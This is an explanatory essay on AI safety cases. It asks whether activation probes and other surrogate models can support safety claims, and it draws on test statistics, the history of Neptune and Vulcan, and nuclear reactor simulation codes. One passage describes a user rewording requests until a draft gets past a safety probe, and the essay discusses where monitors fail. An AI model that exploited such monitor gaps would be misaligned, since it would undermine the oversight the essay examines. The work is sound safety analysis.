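# Can safety cases rest on predictive surrogate models instead of true mechanisms?

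## Safety cases, surrogate models and mechanisms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write them, typically before a decision to build or license something, and a regulator or another reviewer judges whether the argument holds. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been adapting the practice to large AI models. The inner workings of these models come from training rather than line-by-line design, and researchers only partly understand them. Arguments about what a model will do therefore often rely on a surrogate model, a simpler description fitted to answer chosen questions about the system's behaviour. A surrogate can predict well without matching the mechanism, meaning the parts and causal steps that produce the behaviour.

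Britain adopted safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace their spread to oil platforms and railways after later disasters. Older regulation required a company to show that it had followed prescribed design rules. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that its system meets it. Under the British defence standard, which Habli and colleagues quote, a safety case justifies a system only for a particular application and the conditions in which it will run. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, put the burden of proof on the developer and presume a system unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The method has critics, and Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for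 its effectiveness is lacking and that, done badly, it degenerates into paperwork. The review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod's loss in 2006 highlighted that danger.

### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to give its staff an AI assistant that summarises internal documents. The hazard is that a summary discloses personal data, such as a colleague's salary or illness, to someone with no right to see it. The company's safety case must include the four components Buhl and colleagues identify: objectives, scope, arguments and evidence.

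The objective is the top claim, that the assistant is acceptably safe for summarising internal documents because fewer than one summary in a thousand discloses personal data to the wrong reader. The scope is the conditions under which the company makes that claim. Only authorised employees may use the assistant, and only on text from the company's own files. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample claim with much the same limits.

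The company's argument relies on a probe, a small classifier whose input is the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while it drafts a summary. The probe flags drafts that contain forbidden personal data, and ordinary software withholds every flagged draft. A disclosure can reach a reader only if the probe makes a mistake, so the rate of disclosures is no higher than the probe's error rate. The company argues that this error rate is below one in a thousand, based on a trial of 3,000 requests drawn at random from those that staff made. Human reviewers read every draft, and the probe's classification always matched theirs.

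The probe is the surrogate here, and the safety case depends on generalising from 3,000 drafts to all later ones. Lee and colleagues class this as inductive reasoning. They note that confidence in it depends on how well the test conditions represent and cover real use, and that it cannot guarantee future behaviour. It is also the normal way to argue about AI. Of the 112 studies in their review, about forty explicitly use empirical evidence such as test results, while only six use mechanistic evidence, which explains behaviour from the model's internals.

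Engineers from older industries find this lopsided. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one step in the argument. The paper criticises AI safety cases for arguing mostly from the finished model's good behaviour, as the company with the assistant has done.

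### Prediction, control and mechanism

The probe's clean record might seem to support any of three claims. The prediction claim is that the probe's verdicts match what the drafts contain. The control claim is that the probe has found something the company can use to change the network's behaviour, so that reducing certain activations would stop the disclosures. The mechanism claim is that the probe has found the computation that causes the network to include personal data in a summary.

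An instrument can predict an outcome without giving any control over it. A barometer's needle predicts rain fairly well, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. People also commonly control things without understanding their mechanisms. Most drivers, for example, steer and brake competently without knowing how a car works.

The gap between prediction and mechanism is easy to miss in neural networks. A probe detects information encoded in a network's activations, but the network may not use that information. For example, the assistant's activations might encode which folder a document came from. If nearly all the sensitive documents in the trial came from the personnel folder, a probe could score perfectly by recognising the folder. That probe would fail to flag a project plan that mentions a colleague's surgery. The company couldn't tell from the 3,000 trial results whether it had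 this probe or a better one.

A safety case needs to state which claim it makes. The company's argument needs only the prediction claim, provided the prediction remains accurate in use. A developer who proposes to remove a dangerous behaviour by editing activations also needs the control claim. The developer has to support that claim with interventions, which means setting internal parts of the network to chosen values and recording what changes.

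### Measuring a surrogate's error

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, put all such explanations into one mathematical form. An explanation is a surrogate e, and its quality is its expected error over a range of queries:

L_μ(e) = E_q∼μ D( q(C), S_e(q) )

This quantity is the average discrepancy between the system's true answer and the surrogate's answer over many queries q drawn from the distribution μ.

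| Symbol | Meaning | For the assistant's probe |
|---|---|---|
| C | The system: a network together with the inputs of interest | The assistant's network and the staff's requests |
| q | One query about the system | Does this draft contain forbidden personal data? |
| μ | The query distribution: which queries occur in testing, and how often | Observational queries only, on drafts from the trial |
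| ℰ | The class of allowed explanations | Linear classifiers, which add up weighted activations and compare the sum with a threshold |
| e | One explanation from that class | The probe that the company fitted |
| q(C) | The true answer | The reviewers' verdict on the draft |
| S_e(q) | The surrogate's answer | The probe's verdict |
| D | The discrepancy between the two answers | 0 if they agree, 1 if they differ |
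| E | The expected value, an average weighted by how often each query occurs | The average over drafts |
| L_μ(e) | The surrogate's expected error | The probe's error rate |

The best explanation in the class is the e that minimizes L_μ(e). Méloux and colleagues call its remaining error the residual risk. If this error is large, the class is too limited for the job. L_μ(e) is an average over all the queries that might come up, so testers can't observe it directly and instead estimate it from a finite sample.

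Two of these choices matter a good deal for safety, and one is D. Researchers often fit probes with a loss that has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can raise it by any amount. The right-or-wrong score runs from 0 to 1, and the guarantee given below for changed conditions depends on that range.

The other is μ. In the table, "observational" means that the testers watched the network run without changing its activations. A low error on observational queries does not bound the error on interventional ones, such as what the network would write if someone set a group of activations to zero. A control claim based on the probe's test record therefore falls outside the tested range, the part of the possible queries that the evidence covers, even if the documents and users stay the same.

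Claims about mechanisms need still more evidence. A low L_μ(e) shows that e fits, but other explanations in the class may fit equally well, and a researcher who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that rules them out. Méloux and colleagues argue that the most common interpretability tasks do not supply this evidence. They themselves hold that a network has no single correct explanation and that the right kind of description depends on its purpose, but their argument about evidence does not depend on this view.

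### From 3,000 tests to ten million uses

The company saw no errors in 3,000 tests, but the true error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

For n = 3,000 the limit is 0.1%, which is just enough to support the company's top claim. At that rate, the probe would make 10,000 mistakes if the staff made ten million requests. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to distinguish these possibilities. To bring the limit down to one expected mistake in ten million uses, the company would need about 30 million tests without an error.

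Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version of this bound to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983, and works out how far a clean result should shift a reader's beliefs. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench, the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The same result multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur concludes, more generously than most critics of testing, that clean tests are good evidence against common failures but become nearly worthless as the failure gets rarer.

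The 3/n rule also requires testers to fix the number of tests in advance. In practice, testers look at results as they arrive, fix the failures they find and stop when the results look good. They most need to know how likely the next use is to produce a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats this like a naturalist's problem of estimating, from the animals seen so far, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. Its algorithm updates an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure after every test, and the limit stays valid no matter when the testers stop. Like the 3/n rule, the method requires test inputs that come from the same distribution as later use, or that differ from it in a way the testers know.

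### When use differs from the tests

Write ν for the query distribution in use. If ν is the same as μ, the tested error carries over. If not, the damage depends on how far apart the two are, and the usual measure is the total variation distance, TV(μ, ν). This is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any one set of queries. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no queries in common. As long as D lies between 0 and 1,

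L_ν(e) ≤ L_μ(e) + TV(μ, ν)

Moving from μ to ν takes probability away from some queries and gives it to others, and the total amount moved is TV(μ, ν). The surrogate's expected error can rise by at most this amount. It rises by the full amount when the surrogate is always right on the queries that lost probability and always wrong on the queries that gained it.

In the assistant example, the probe's tested error is 0.1%. Suppose that after the trial the company buys a Polish firm, and 2% of requests now concern documents in Polish, which the trial did not include. The other 98% of requests have the same mix as before, so the total variation distance is 0.02, and the bound on the error in use is 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%. This is close to the exact worst case, in which the probe is wrong on every Polish document and the error is 0.98 × 0.1% + 2% = 2.098%. The bound is 21 times the rate in the top claim.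 Over ten million requests, it would allow about 210,000 mistakes, 200,000 of them on Polish documents.

More English tests would not help much. Even if the company had run a million of them and reduced the tested error to almost zero, the bound would still be 2%. The probe may work well on Polish, but the trial gives no reason to think so.

Conditions of use support a safety case by keeping ν close to μ. An example is a rule, enforced by software, that the assistant accepts only English text. Lee and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which the system detects that it has left its validated limits and hands over to a human. The detector then needs its own safety argument, with its own error rate and tested range.

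Testing can also miss a region of use that lies inside the test distribution, if the region is rare there and common later. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. If one test request in 10,000 falls in such a region, a trial of 3,000 requests has about a 26% chance of including even one, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 requests. Srivastava also proves that, for some systems, better analysis of the test results cannot solve this problem. If a network's safe and unsafe versions behave identically everywhere outside the rare region, any estimate of its risk in use based on the outputs of randomly drawn tests must, in the worst case, have an average error of at least a calculable amount. With 3,000 tests, and a region that grows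 from one request in 10,000 to 2% of use, Srivastava's formula gives a minimum of 0.37 percentage points, nearly four times the company's tested error rate.

The bound also has a practical limitation, because TV(μ, ν) depends on ν and the test results contain no information about ν. Any figure for the distance must be based on something else, such as records of earlier use or a barrier that keeps certain queries out.

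### Averages and worst queries

L_μ(e) is an average, so it can be low despite total failure on particular queries. An average error of 0.1% could come from a probe that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake on every draft, or from one that is always wrong on a kind of draft that makes up a thousandth of the total and never wrong otherwise. If a query has a share w of the distribution, its own discrepancy can be at most L_μ(e)/w. An average error of 0.1% therefore puts no limit on the discrepancy for any query whose share is 0.1% or less, and in a system that accepts free text, nearly every individual query is far rarer than that.

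This may not matter much for an honest user, but it matters when people look for queries the probe gets wrong. An employee who wants to know a colleague's salary can reword the request until a draft slips past the probe. This produces a query distribution concentrated on the probe's mistakes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) observes that tests can miss rare failures because test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, at least one is almost certain in ten million uses. The paper therefore estimates the risk from the worst query separately from the average risk. Its method estimates the probability that each test query produces the harmful output, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of queries.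 In tests on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, it used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This is more useful than measuring only the average risk, but it assumes that the small and large sets of queries come from the same distribution.

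### Beyond the tested range

Kaur lists three requirements for inferring a system's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests: a sample large enough to detect the problem, test inputs that represent later use, and some reason to think that passing reflects a real property of the system that extends beyond the particular test items. More money and time can provide a large enough sample, but the other two requirements call for knowledge from outside the test results.

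Many interpretability researchers hope that understanding a network's mechanism will justify extending a safety claim beyond the cases tested. An account of why the network leaves out personal data might show that the document's language makes no difference. The company could then extend its claim to Polish without 3,000 more tests. But the account must also hold outside the data it was tested on. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) make the same point about using interpretability in a safety case. Encouragingly, internal features that they found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet using only text also responded to matching images, though they called this observation very preliminary.

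A safety case may not need the true mechanism, because a description that is not the mechanism can sometimes predict behavior outside the data it was based on. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports experiments on small artificial tasks using attention patterns, which record the parts of an input a network draws on. Researchers could use simple analysis of these patterns to identify the rule a network would follow on unfamiliar inputs, even when the network did not use the patterns in any straightforward way to carry out the rule.

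Astronomers and engineers had to decide how far to trust successful models long before language models existed, and their record includes both successes and fatal mistakes. What could justify a claim beyond the range in which a model was tested?

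## Neptune and Vulcan: does predictive success show that a theory is true?

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice used Newton's theory of gravity to infer that an unknown planet existed. In 1846 he deduced Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and astronomers in Berlin found it within a degree of the place he gave. In 1859 he attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another planet, which he named Vulcan, but that planet does not exist. His reasoning was much the same both times. Philosophers who disagree about whether a successful theory must be true have to explain both results.

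### A planet found by calculation

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then realised that earlier observers had recorded it 17 times as a star, which gave them positions going back to 1690. They could not fit the old and new positions to one orbit, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how the gap between the predicted and observed positions almost vanished around 1830 and then grew larger than ever. To explain the gap, astronomers suggested that a comet had struck Uranus, that a thin medium was slowing it, that it had a massive moon, or that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun.

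Le Verrier ruled out the comet, the medium and the moon. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) shows from Le Verrier's papers that he would consider a change in the law of gravity only as a last resort. That left an unseen planet. Astronomers normally started with a planet's mass and orbit and calculated its pull on its neighbours. Le Verrier had to work backwards from the irregularities of Uranus to the mass and orbit of whatever caused them. To make this manageable, he assumed that the planet moved in the plane of the Earth's orbit, and he used a rule of thumb about how planets are spaced to set its starting distance from the Sun at twice that of Uranus. He then looked for the mass and orbit that left the smallest errors in the predicted positions of Uranus. With the new planet included, the errors shrank to a few arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600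 of a degree).

On 18 September 1846 Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, and asked him to look for the planet. The letter arrived on 23 September. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they came to one the chart did not show. By the next night it had moved. It was 52 arcminutes, just under a degree, from the predicted place. Galle's director called the discovery the most brilliant proof imaginable of universal attraction.

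Within two years, better measurements showed that Le Verrier had been right about little except the direction.

| | Le Verrier's prediction, August 1846 | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Direction as seen from the Sun | 326°32′ | 327°24′ |
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth's = 1) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Time to complete an orbit | 217 years | 165 years |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circle) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
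| Mass as a fraction of the Sun's | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

Le Verrier had stated that the planet's average distance from the Sun must lie between 35.04 and 37.90 astronomical units, but Neptune's true average distance fell outside those limits. In 1848 the physicist Jacques Babinet told the French Academy of Sciences that nobody still thought Neptune was the planet Le Verrier had calculated.

Le Verrier answered by limiting his claim. He said that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only from 1812 to 1842, and that he could not predict its position long after the disturbance had ended. His calculated direction was never more than seven and a half degrees out over 80 years. A large error in direction would have spoiled the fit to the observations of Uranus, but he had placed Neptune too far away and made it too heavy, and these errors largely cancelled in its calculated pull on Uranus.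 The observations therefore tested the direction well and the mass and distance poorly, even though the calculation gave precise figures for all three.

### A planet that fitted and did not exist

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should move the perihelion by 526.7 arcseconds a century. He compared his theory with 21 timed observations of Mercury crossing the Sun's face between 1697 and 1848, and found errors of several minutes. Adding 38 arcseconds a century to the perihelion's motion brought all 21 observations within a second of the theory.

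One possible explanation was that Venus was a tenth heavier than astronomers thought, but that would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis more than observations allowed. Le Verrier concluded that an unknown planet, or a swarm of smaller bodies, lay inside Mercury's orbit. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to tell him that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him closely and reported the sighting to the Academy in January 1860. He calculated an orbit of 19 days and 17 hours for the supposed planet, Vulcan, and predicted further crossings, which did not occur. Astronomers kept searching for it during solar eclipses until 1908.

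The good fit to Mercury's orbit had proved very little. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (Pogossian, 2022) adjusts Vulcan's orbit to explain the anomaly precisely and derives how the size of the effect depends on Vulcan's mass and its distance from Mercury. With two adjustable numbers and only one number to explain, some combination was likely to work. The astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity instead. He showed that replacing the exponent 2 in Newton's inverse-square law with 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's orbit. But *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) points out that the same exponent spoiled the predictions for other planets.

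Berche and Medina also give the modern figures. Seen from the Earth, Mercury's perihelion moves by 5,599.74 arcseconds a century. The wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.6 arcseconds, and the pull of the other planets for another 531.5. This leaves 42.56, with an uncertainty of 0.94. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives 43.03.

Newton's equation for the orbit of a planet around the Sun is

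d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h²

and general relativity adds one term to it:

d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c²

Here u is 1 divided by the planet's distance from the Sun, φ is the angle it has travelled around the Sun, G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, h is the planet's angular momentum per unit of mass, and c is the speed of light. Newton's equation gives an ellipse that stays fixed in space. For Mercury, the extra term is about 80 billionths the size of the term before it, and it turns the ellipse by that fraction of a full circle on each orbit. That is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury makes in a century. For Uranus, the extra term is about fifty times smaller in proportion and each orbit takes 84 years, so Le Verrier could not have noticed in 1846 that the term was missing from Newton's equation.

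Einstein presented his result to the Prussian Academy on 18 November 1915. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, put the gap known at the time at 45 ± 5 arcseconds. An earlier version of his theory had given only 18. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, treats this as a case of an already known fact supporting a theory. Such support often counts for less than a new prediction like Neptune's position, because a theorist can adjust a theory to fit a known fact. But Einstein's final theory had nothing to adjust, because the Sun's mass, Mercury's orbit and the speed of light fix the answer.

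### Realists and their critics

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can see. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Laudan (1981) spells out the realist reasoning in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. On this view, theories would usually succeed if they were roughly true and the things they mention existed. They do succeed, so they are probably roughly true.

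Neptune seems an ideal example for Putnam's argument, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for Galle to find a planet on the first night, within a degree of its predicted position, if no planet had been pulling on Uranus. But the discovery supported less than his director thought, since the planet's predicted orbit was wrong and Newton's theory is, strictly speaking, false. Vulcan is more awkward for realists. If matching 150 years of observations to within a second counts as success, Putnam's argument supports a planet that doesn't exist. Many realists reply that only new predictions count, and Vulcan's failed. With that restriction, the argument gives the right answer about whether each planet exists, but it still gives Newton's theory too much credit.

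Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that scientists can accept a theory without believing that it is true. On this view, called constructive empiricism, they need only believe that the theory is empirically adequate, which means that everything it implies about observable things is true. An astronomer could use gravitational forces in every calculation and remain undecided about whether such forces exist. This caution would have avoided a mistake about forces but not about Vulcan, because planets are observable by van Fraassen's standard, since someone close enough could see them with the naked eye. Anyone who accepted the Vulcan hypothesis would therefore have had to believe that Vulcan existed.

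Empirical adequacy is also a strong property, because it requires a theory to be right about all observable events, including those nobody has checked. Newton's theory never had it, since Mercury was departing from the theory's predictions long before anyone noticed. A developer who gives up on finding an AI system's mechanism and claims only that a surrogate predicts well faces the same difficulty, because the surrogate may fail in cases nobody has checked.

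Laudan attacked the link between success and truth by listing theories that worked well but described things that don't exist. These include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston that chemists thought burning materials gave off, and the ether that physicists thought carried light. His definition of success covers effective interventions as well as correct predictions, so the examples also count against inferring a true mechanism from successful control. Truth doesn't guarantee success either. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for some thirty years, although continents do move.

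Newton's theory only partly fits Laudan's examples, because much of it survives in Einstein's. Realists use cases like this to reply to Laudan. They claim truth only for the parts of a false theory that produced its success, a strategy that Vickers (2013) examines in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*. The prediction of Neptune relied on the force law, and the rule of thumb about distance turned out not to matter much. But this is easier to see now than it was in 1846. Stanford (2003) calls the leading replies to Laudan Pyrrhic victories, chiefly because they use hindsight to identify the parts that produced the success. Vickers considers a method for identifying in advance at least some of the parts that don't contribute. A safety case needs a method like this, because a reviewer has to decide before the system goes into use.

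John Worrall proposed in 1989 that the part of a theory that survives its replacement is its structure, as expressed in its equations. In his main example, Augustin Fresnel derived laws for the reflection of light by treating the ether as an elastic solid. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced that solid with an electromagnetic field but kept the form of the laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes a passage in which Worrall says that more than the successful predictions carried over, but less than the full mechanism.

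Structural realism best explains why Newton's theory predicted Neptune, since Einstein's equation is Newton's plus a term that hardly affects Uranus. It would have been less useful in 1859, because an astronomer who trusted only Newton's equation could not have told whether the extra 38 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession came from an unseen planet or a term missing from the equation. The earlier discrepancy, in Uranus's orbit, had come from an unseen planet.

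### Causes that hold over a range

James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), allows a more graded answer than true or false. In Woodward's theory, one thing causes another if an ideal intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is ideal if it affects the second thing only through the first. By this test, the position of a barometer's needle does not cause rain. A general rule explains something if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under some range of interventions.

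A rule can explain even if it holds only over a limited range. For example, the force in a spring is proportional to how far someone stretches it, and this rule correctly predicts the force at longer or shorter stretches until the spring deforms permanently. A rule that holds over a wider range gives a deeper explanation.

Woodward allows interventions that nobody can carry out, such as moving a planet. They only have to make sense, and the theory has to make a definite prediction about them, for example about how Uranus would have moved if Neptune had been twice as heavy. Newton's theory makes accurate predictions where gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light. Einstein's equations are accurate over a larger range, which includes Mercury's orbit at the precision astronomers can measure. Hall's adjusted exponent did not carry over to the other planets.

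Whether a model captures the mechanism is therefore partly a matter of degree. Whether Neptune pulls on Uranus is a yes-or-no question, as is whether Vulcan exists, but a description of how the pull works can be accurate over a narrow or a wide range of changes. In a safety case, the developer could state under which changes to the system and its inputs a surrogate is supposed to remain accurate, and then test some of them. This would require more evidence than a good test score, but not a complete account of the mechanism.

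### Which description of a network is real?

Much of the realism debate concerns things that nobody can observe, such as forces and electrons. By contrast, researchers with access to a neural network can read every activation and every weight (the numbers that training adjusts), change any of them and run the network again. Le Verrier could not do this with the solar system. The dispute about networks is over whether higher-level descriptions, such as the claim that some group of activations represents deception, describe real features of the network or are only convenient summaries.

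In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett suggested that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every element. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A five-cell shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that the glider will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without working out what any single cell does. The rule mentions only cells, but for Dennett the glider is real too. The prediction fails if the glider runs into something, and people who use such shortcuts accept some errors in return for much less work. Two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one is right.

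This is a reasonable account of what makes a high-level description more than a fiction, but a description can satisfy it and still be unsafe to rely on. In the earlier example of the document assistant, the link between the personnel folder and personal data is a real pattern in the trial documents by Dennett's test, but a probe that relied on it would fail on other folders. Researchers need the kind of interventions Woodward describes to find out whether the network itself uses the pattern.

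Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that each network has one true breakdown into parts. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a network's activations as simpler features. Depending on its settings, it may find one broad feature or several narrower ones in the same place. Researchers often treat this as a defect because they assume that only one answer can be correct. Biologists don't usually assume this. They can explain a behaviour by neurons firing, and the firing by channels opening in the cell membrane, and both explanations describe mechanisms. Williams and colleagues would judge a breakdown by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They also think researchers draw too sharp a line between behavioural and mechanistic evidence, since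 a network's odd failures can help show which algorithm it runs.

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, puts more weight on usefulness. The paper discusses very simple surrogates, such as short checklists and decision trees, that help people without technical training understand a complex model. In one example, a checklist for deciding whether to release or detain defendants before trial used only a person's age and any earlier failure to appear in court, and it did as well as a complex model that used 64 features. Páez argues that the value of such surrogates comes from helping people use and influence the system, which can justify giving up some accuracy. It can't come from resembling the original, because many different surrogates may be equally accurate.

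That seems right for a defendant who wants to understand a decision, but it is a poor standard for a safety case, where a loss of accuracy may itself cause harm. Páez also says there is no known ground truth for these surrogates to match. This is true when choosing between equally accurate surrogates, but anyone who can run the original model can check whether a surrogate predicts its outputs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the practical outlook and adds a stricter condition. Méloux and colleagues argue that how well an explanation performs is objective once researchers have chosen their queries, the allowed explanations and the measure of error. A realist needs evidence that can single out one explanation, which they call identifiability. They warn that nobody can obtain it by asking fewer questions, because if at least one explanation answers every query correctly, removing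 queries cannot reduce the number that do.

The motion of Mercury's perihelion, taken alone, was compatible with a heavier Venus, a hidden planet, a slightly different exponent in Newton's law of gravity, or a new theory of gravity. Astronomers used other observations to eliminate the first three. They ruled out a heavier Venus using the tilt of the Earth's axis, a hidden planet by searching the sky around the eclipsed Sun, and a different exponent using the orbits of the other planets.

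## Reactor accident codes: safety shown by simulation

Nuclear engineers can't directly check their most important predictions, because nobody would break the largest pipe of a commercial reactor to test its emergency cooling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore accepts computer simulations as evidence that a plant would survive such an accident. The simulation programs, called codes, are surrogate models of a plant in a state it has never been in. Engineers and regulators have argued since the 1970s over how far to rely on them.

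### The accident and the rule

In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps drive hot water past thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding, that hold the uranium fuel. The water is far above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because it is under about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a large pipe breaks, most of the water flashes to steam and rushes out within about half a minute, a phase called blowdown. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6% of the reactor's full power. Emergency systems inject cold water, which has to refill the bottom of the vessel and then rise through the hot fuel, a phase called reflood. If the cladding gets too hot before the water arrives, it reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the cladding brittle.

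The US rule on this accident, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from 1974. Its current text, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, sets limits that a company's calculated results must meet. The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17% of its thickness anywhere. The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the fuel needs it. Companies must calculate breaks of various sizes and locations, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends.

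In 1974 engineers knew too little to predict these temperatures well, so the NRC required assumptions that would raise the calculated temperatures. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* still contains them. The company must assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power (unless it can justify a smaller allowance for instrument error) and that radioactive decay produces 1.2 times the heat given in a 1971 standard. Together these two assumptions add about 22% to the decay heat. The company must also assume that the cladding always has enough steam to react with, that the emergency equipment suffers its most damaging single failure, and that any emergency water injected while steam is still carrying it out of the break is lost. The NRC counts about 40 required and acceptable features.

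An Appendix K calculation is therefore a deliberately inaccurate surrogate. Its errors don't matter to a safety case as long as they make the calculated core temperature higher than the real one would be. The errors turned out to be large. When an early study removed five of the assumptions one after another, the calculated peak temperature during reflood fell by about 700 °F.

But it takes physical knowledge to be sure whether an error overstates or understates the danger. Appendix K originally listed the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation as an acceptable formula, but later research showed that it could overestimate how fast the cladding loses heat and so underestimate its temperature. The NRC took the formula off the list in 1988. It let companies with approved calculations keep using it, because the other assumptions more than made up for the error, but only until they made changes that reduced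 the calculated peak cladding temperature by 50 °F or more.

The same revision, published in the Federal Register (1988), also let companies use a realistic, or best-estimate, code if they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC argued that Appendix K did not show what would actually happen in an accident, that it might lead to worse cooling systems and procedures, and that it restricted some reactors needlessly and raised the cost of electricity. One opponent replied that saving money was the only reason for the change and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC answered that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and can shrink as the uncertainty does.

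### Fourteen steps

The NRC and its contractors developed the code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU) method to show that a company could meet the new requirement. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) sets out the method's 14 steps and applies them to a large break in a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops.

The analysts first choose one accident and one plant, because a code that handles one accident well may handle another badly. Experts then list the physical processes that would occur in each part of the plant and rank them by their effect on the safety limits, since there are too many to study them all. For the large break, the important ones included the flow out of the break, the heat stored in the fuel, the behaviour of the pumps when steam mixes with the water, and steam binding, in which steam from the core builds up pressure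 that slows the rising water. This ranking is the first step that depends on knowledge of mechanism. If the experts overlook a process, the later steps may assign it no uncertainty.

Next the analysts freeze the code so that nobody can alter it after the evaluation. They also check whether it has adequate equations for each important process. The code in the demonstration, TRAC-PF1/MOD1, had none for nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water, so the team noted the gap and estimated its effect separately.

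The frozen code then has to reproduce experiments. Some isolate a single process, such as water falling against rising steam, while others imitate a whole accident in a small facility. A code divides a plant into cells and calculates conditions in each one, and CSAU requires the same scheme of cells for the experiments and for the plant. Otherwise an analyst could redraw the cells until the code matched every experiment. *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), NRC's guide to the realistic option, also calls for comparisons of quantities other than peak temperature, to find errors that cancel each other out, as Le Verrier's errors in Neptune's mass and distance did.

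Finally, the analysts work out how much all the uncertainties together could change the result. The CSAU team ran the code with different values for seven inputs, including how well the fuel conducts heat and how fast water leaves the break, usually changing two or three at once. It fitted simpler formulas to the resulting 184 peak temperatures and sampled those formulas 50,000 times. The formulas were in effect a surrogate for the code, which is itself a surrogate. Because published data gave no reason to think some values of an input were more likely than others, the team treated every value in the input's range as equally likely. It then added allowances, or biases, for five effects that the sampling left out.

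| Peak cladding temperature (°F) | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the samples | 1,162 | 978 | 758 |
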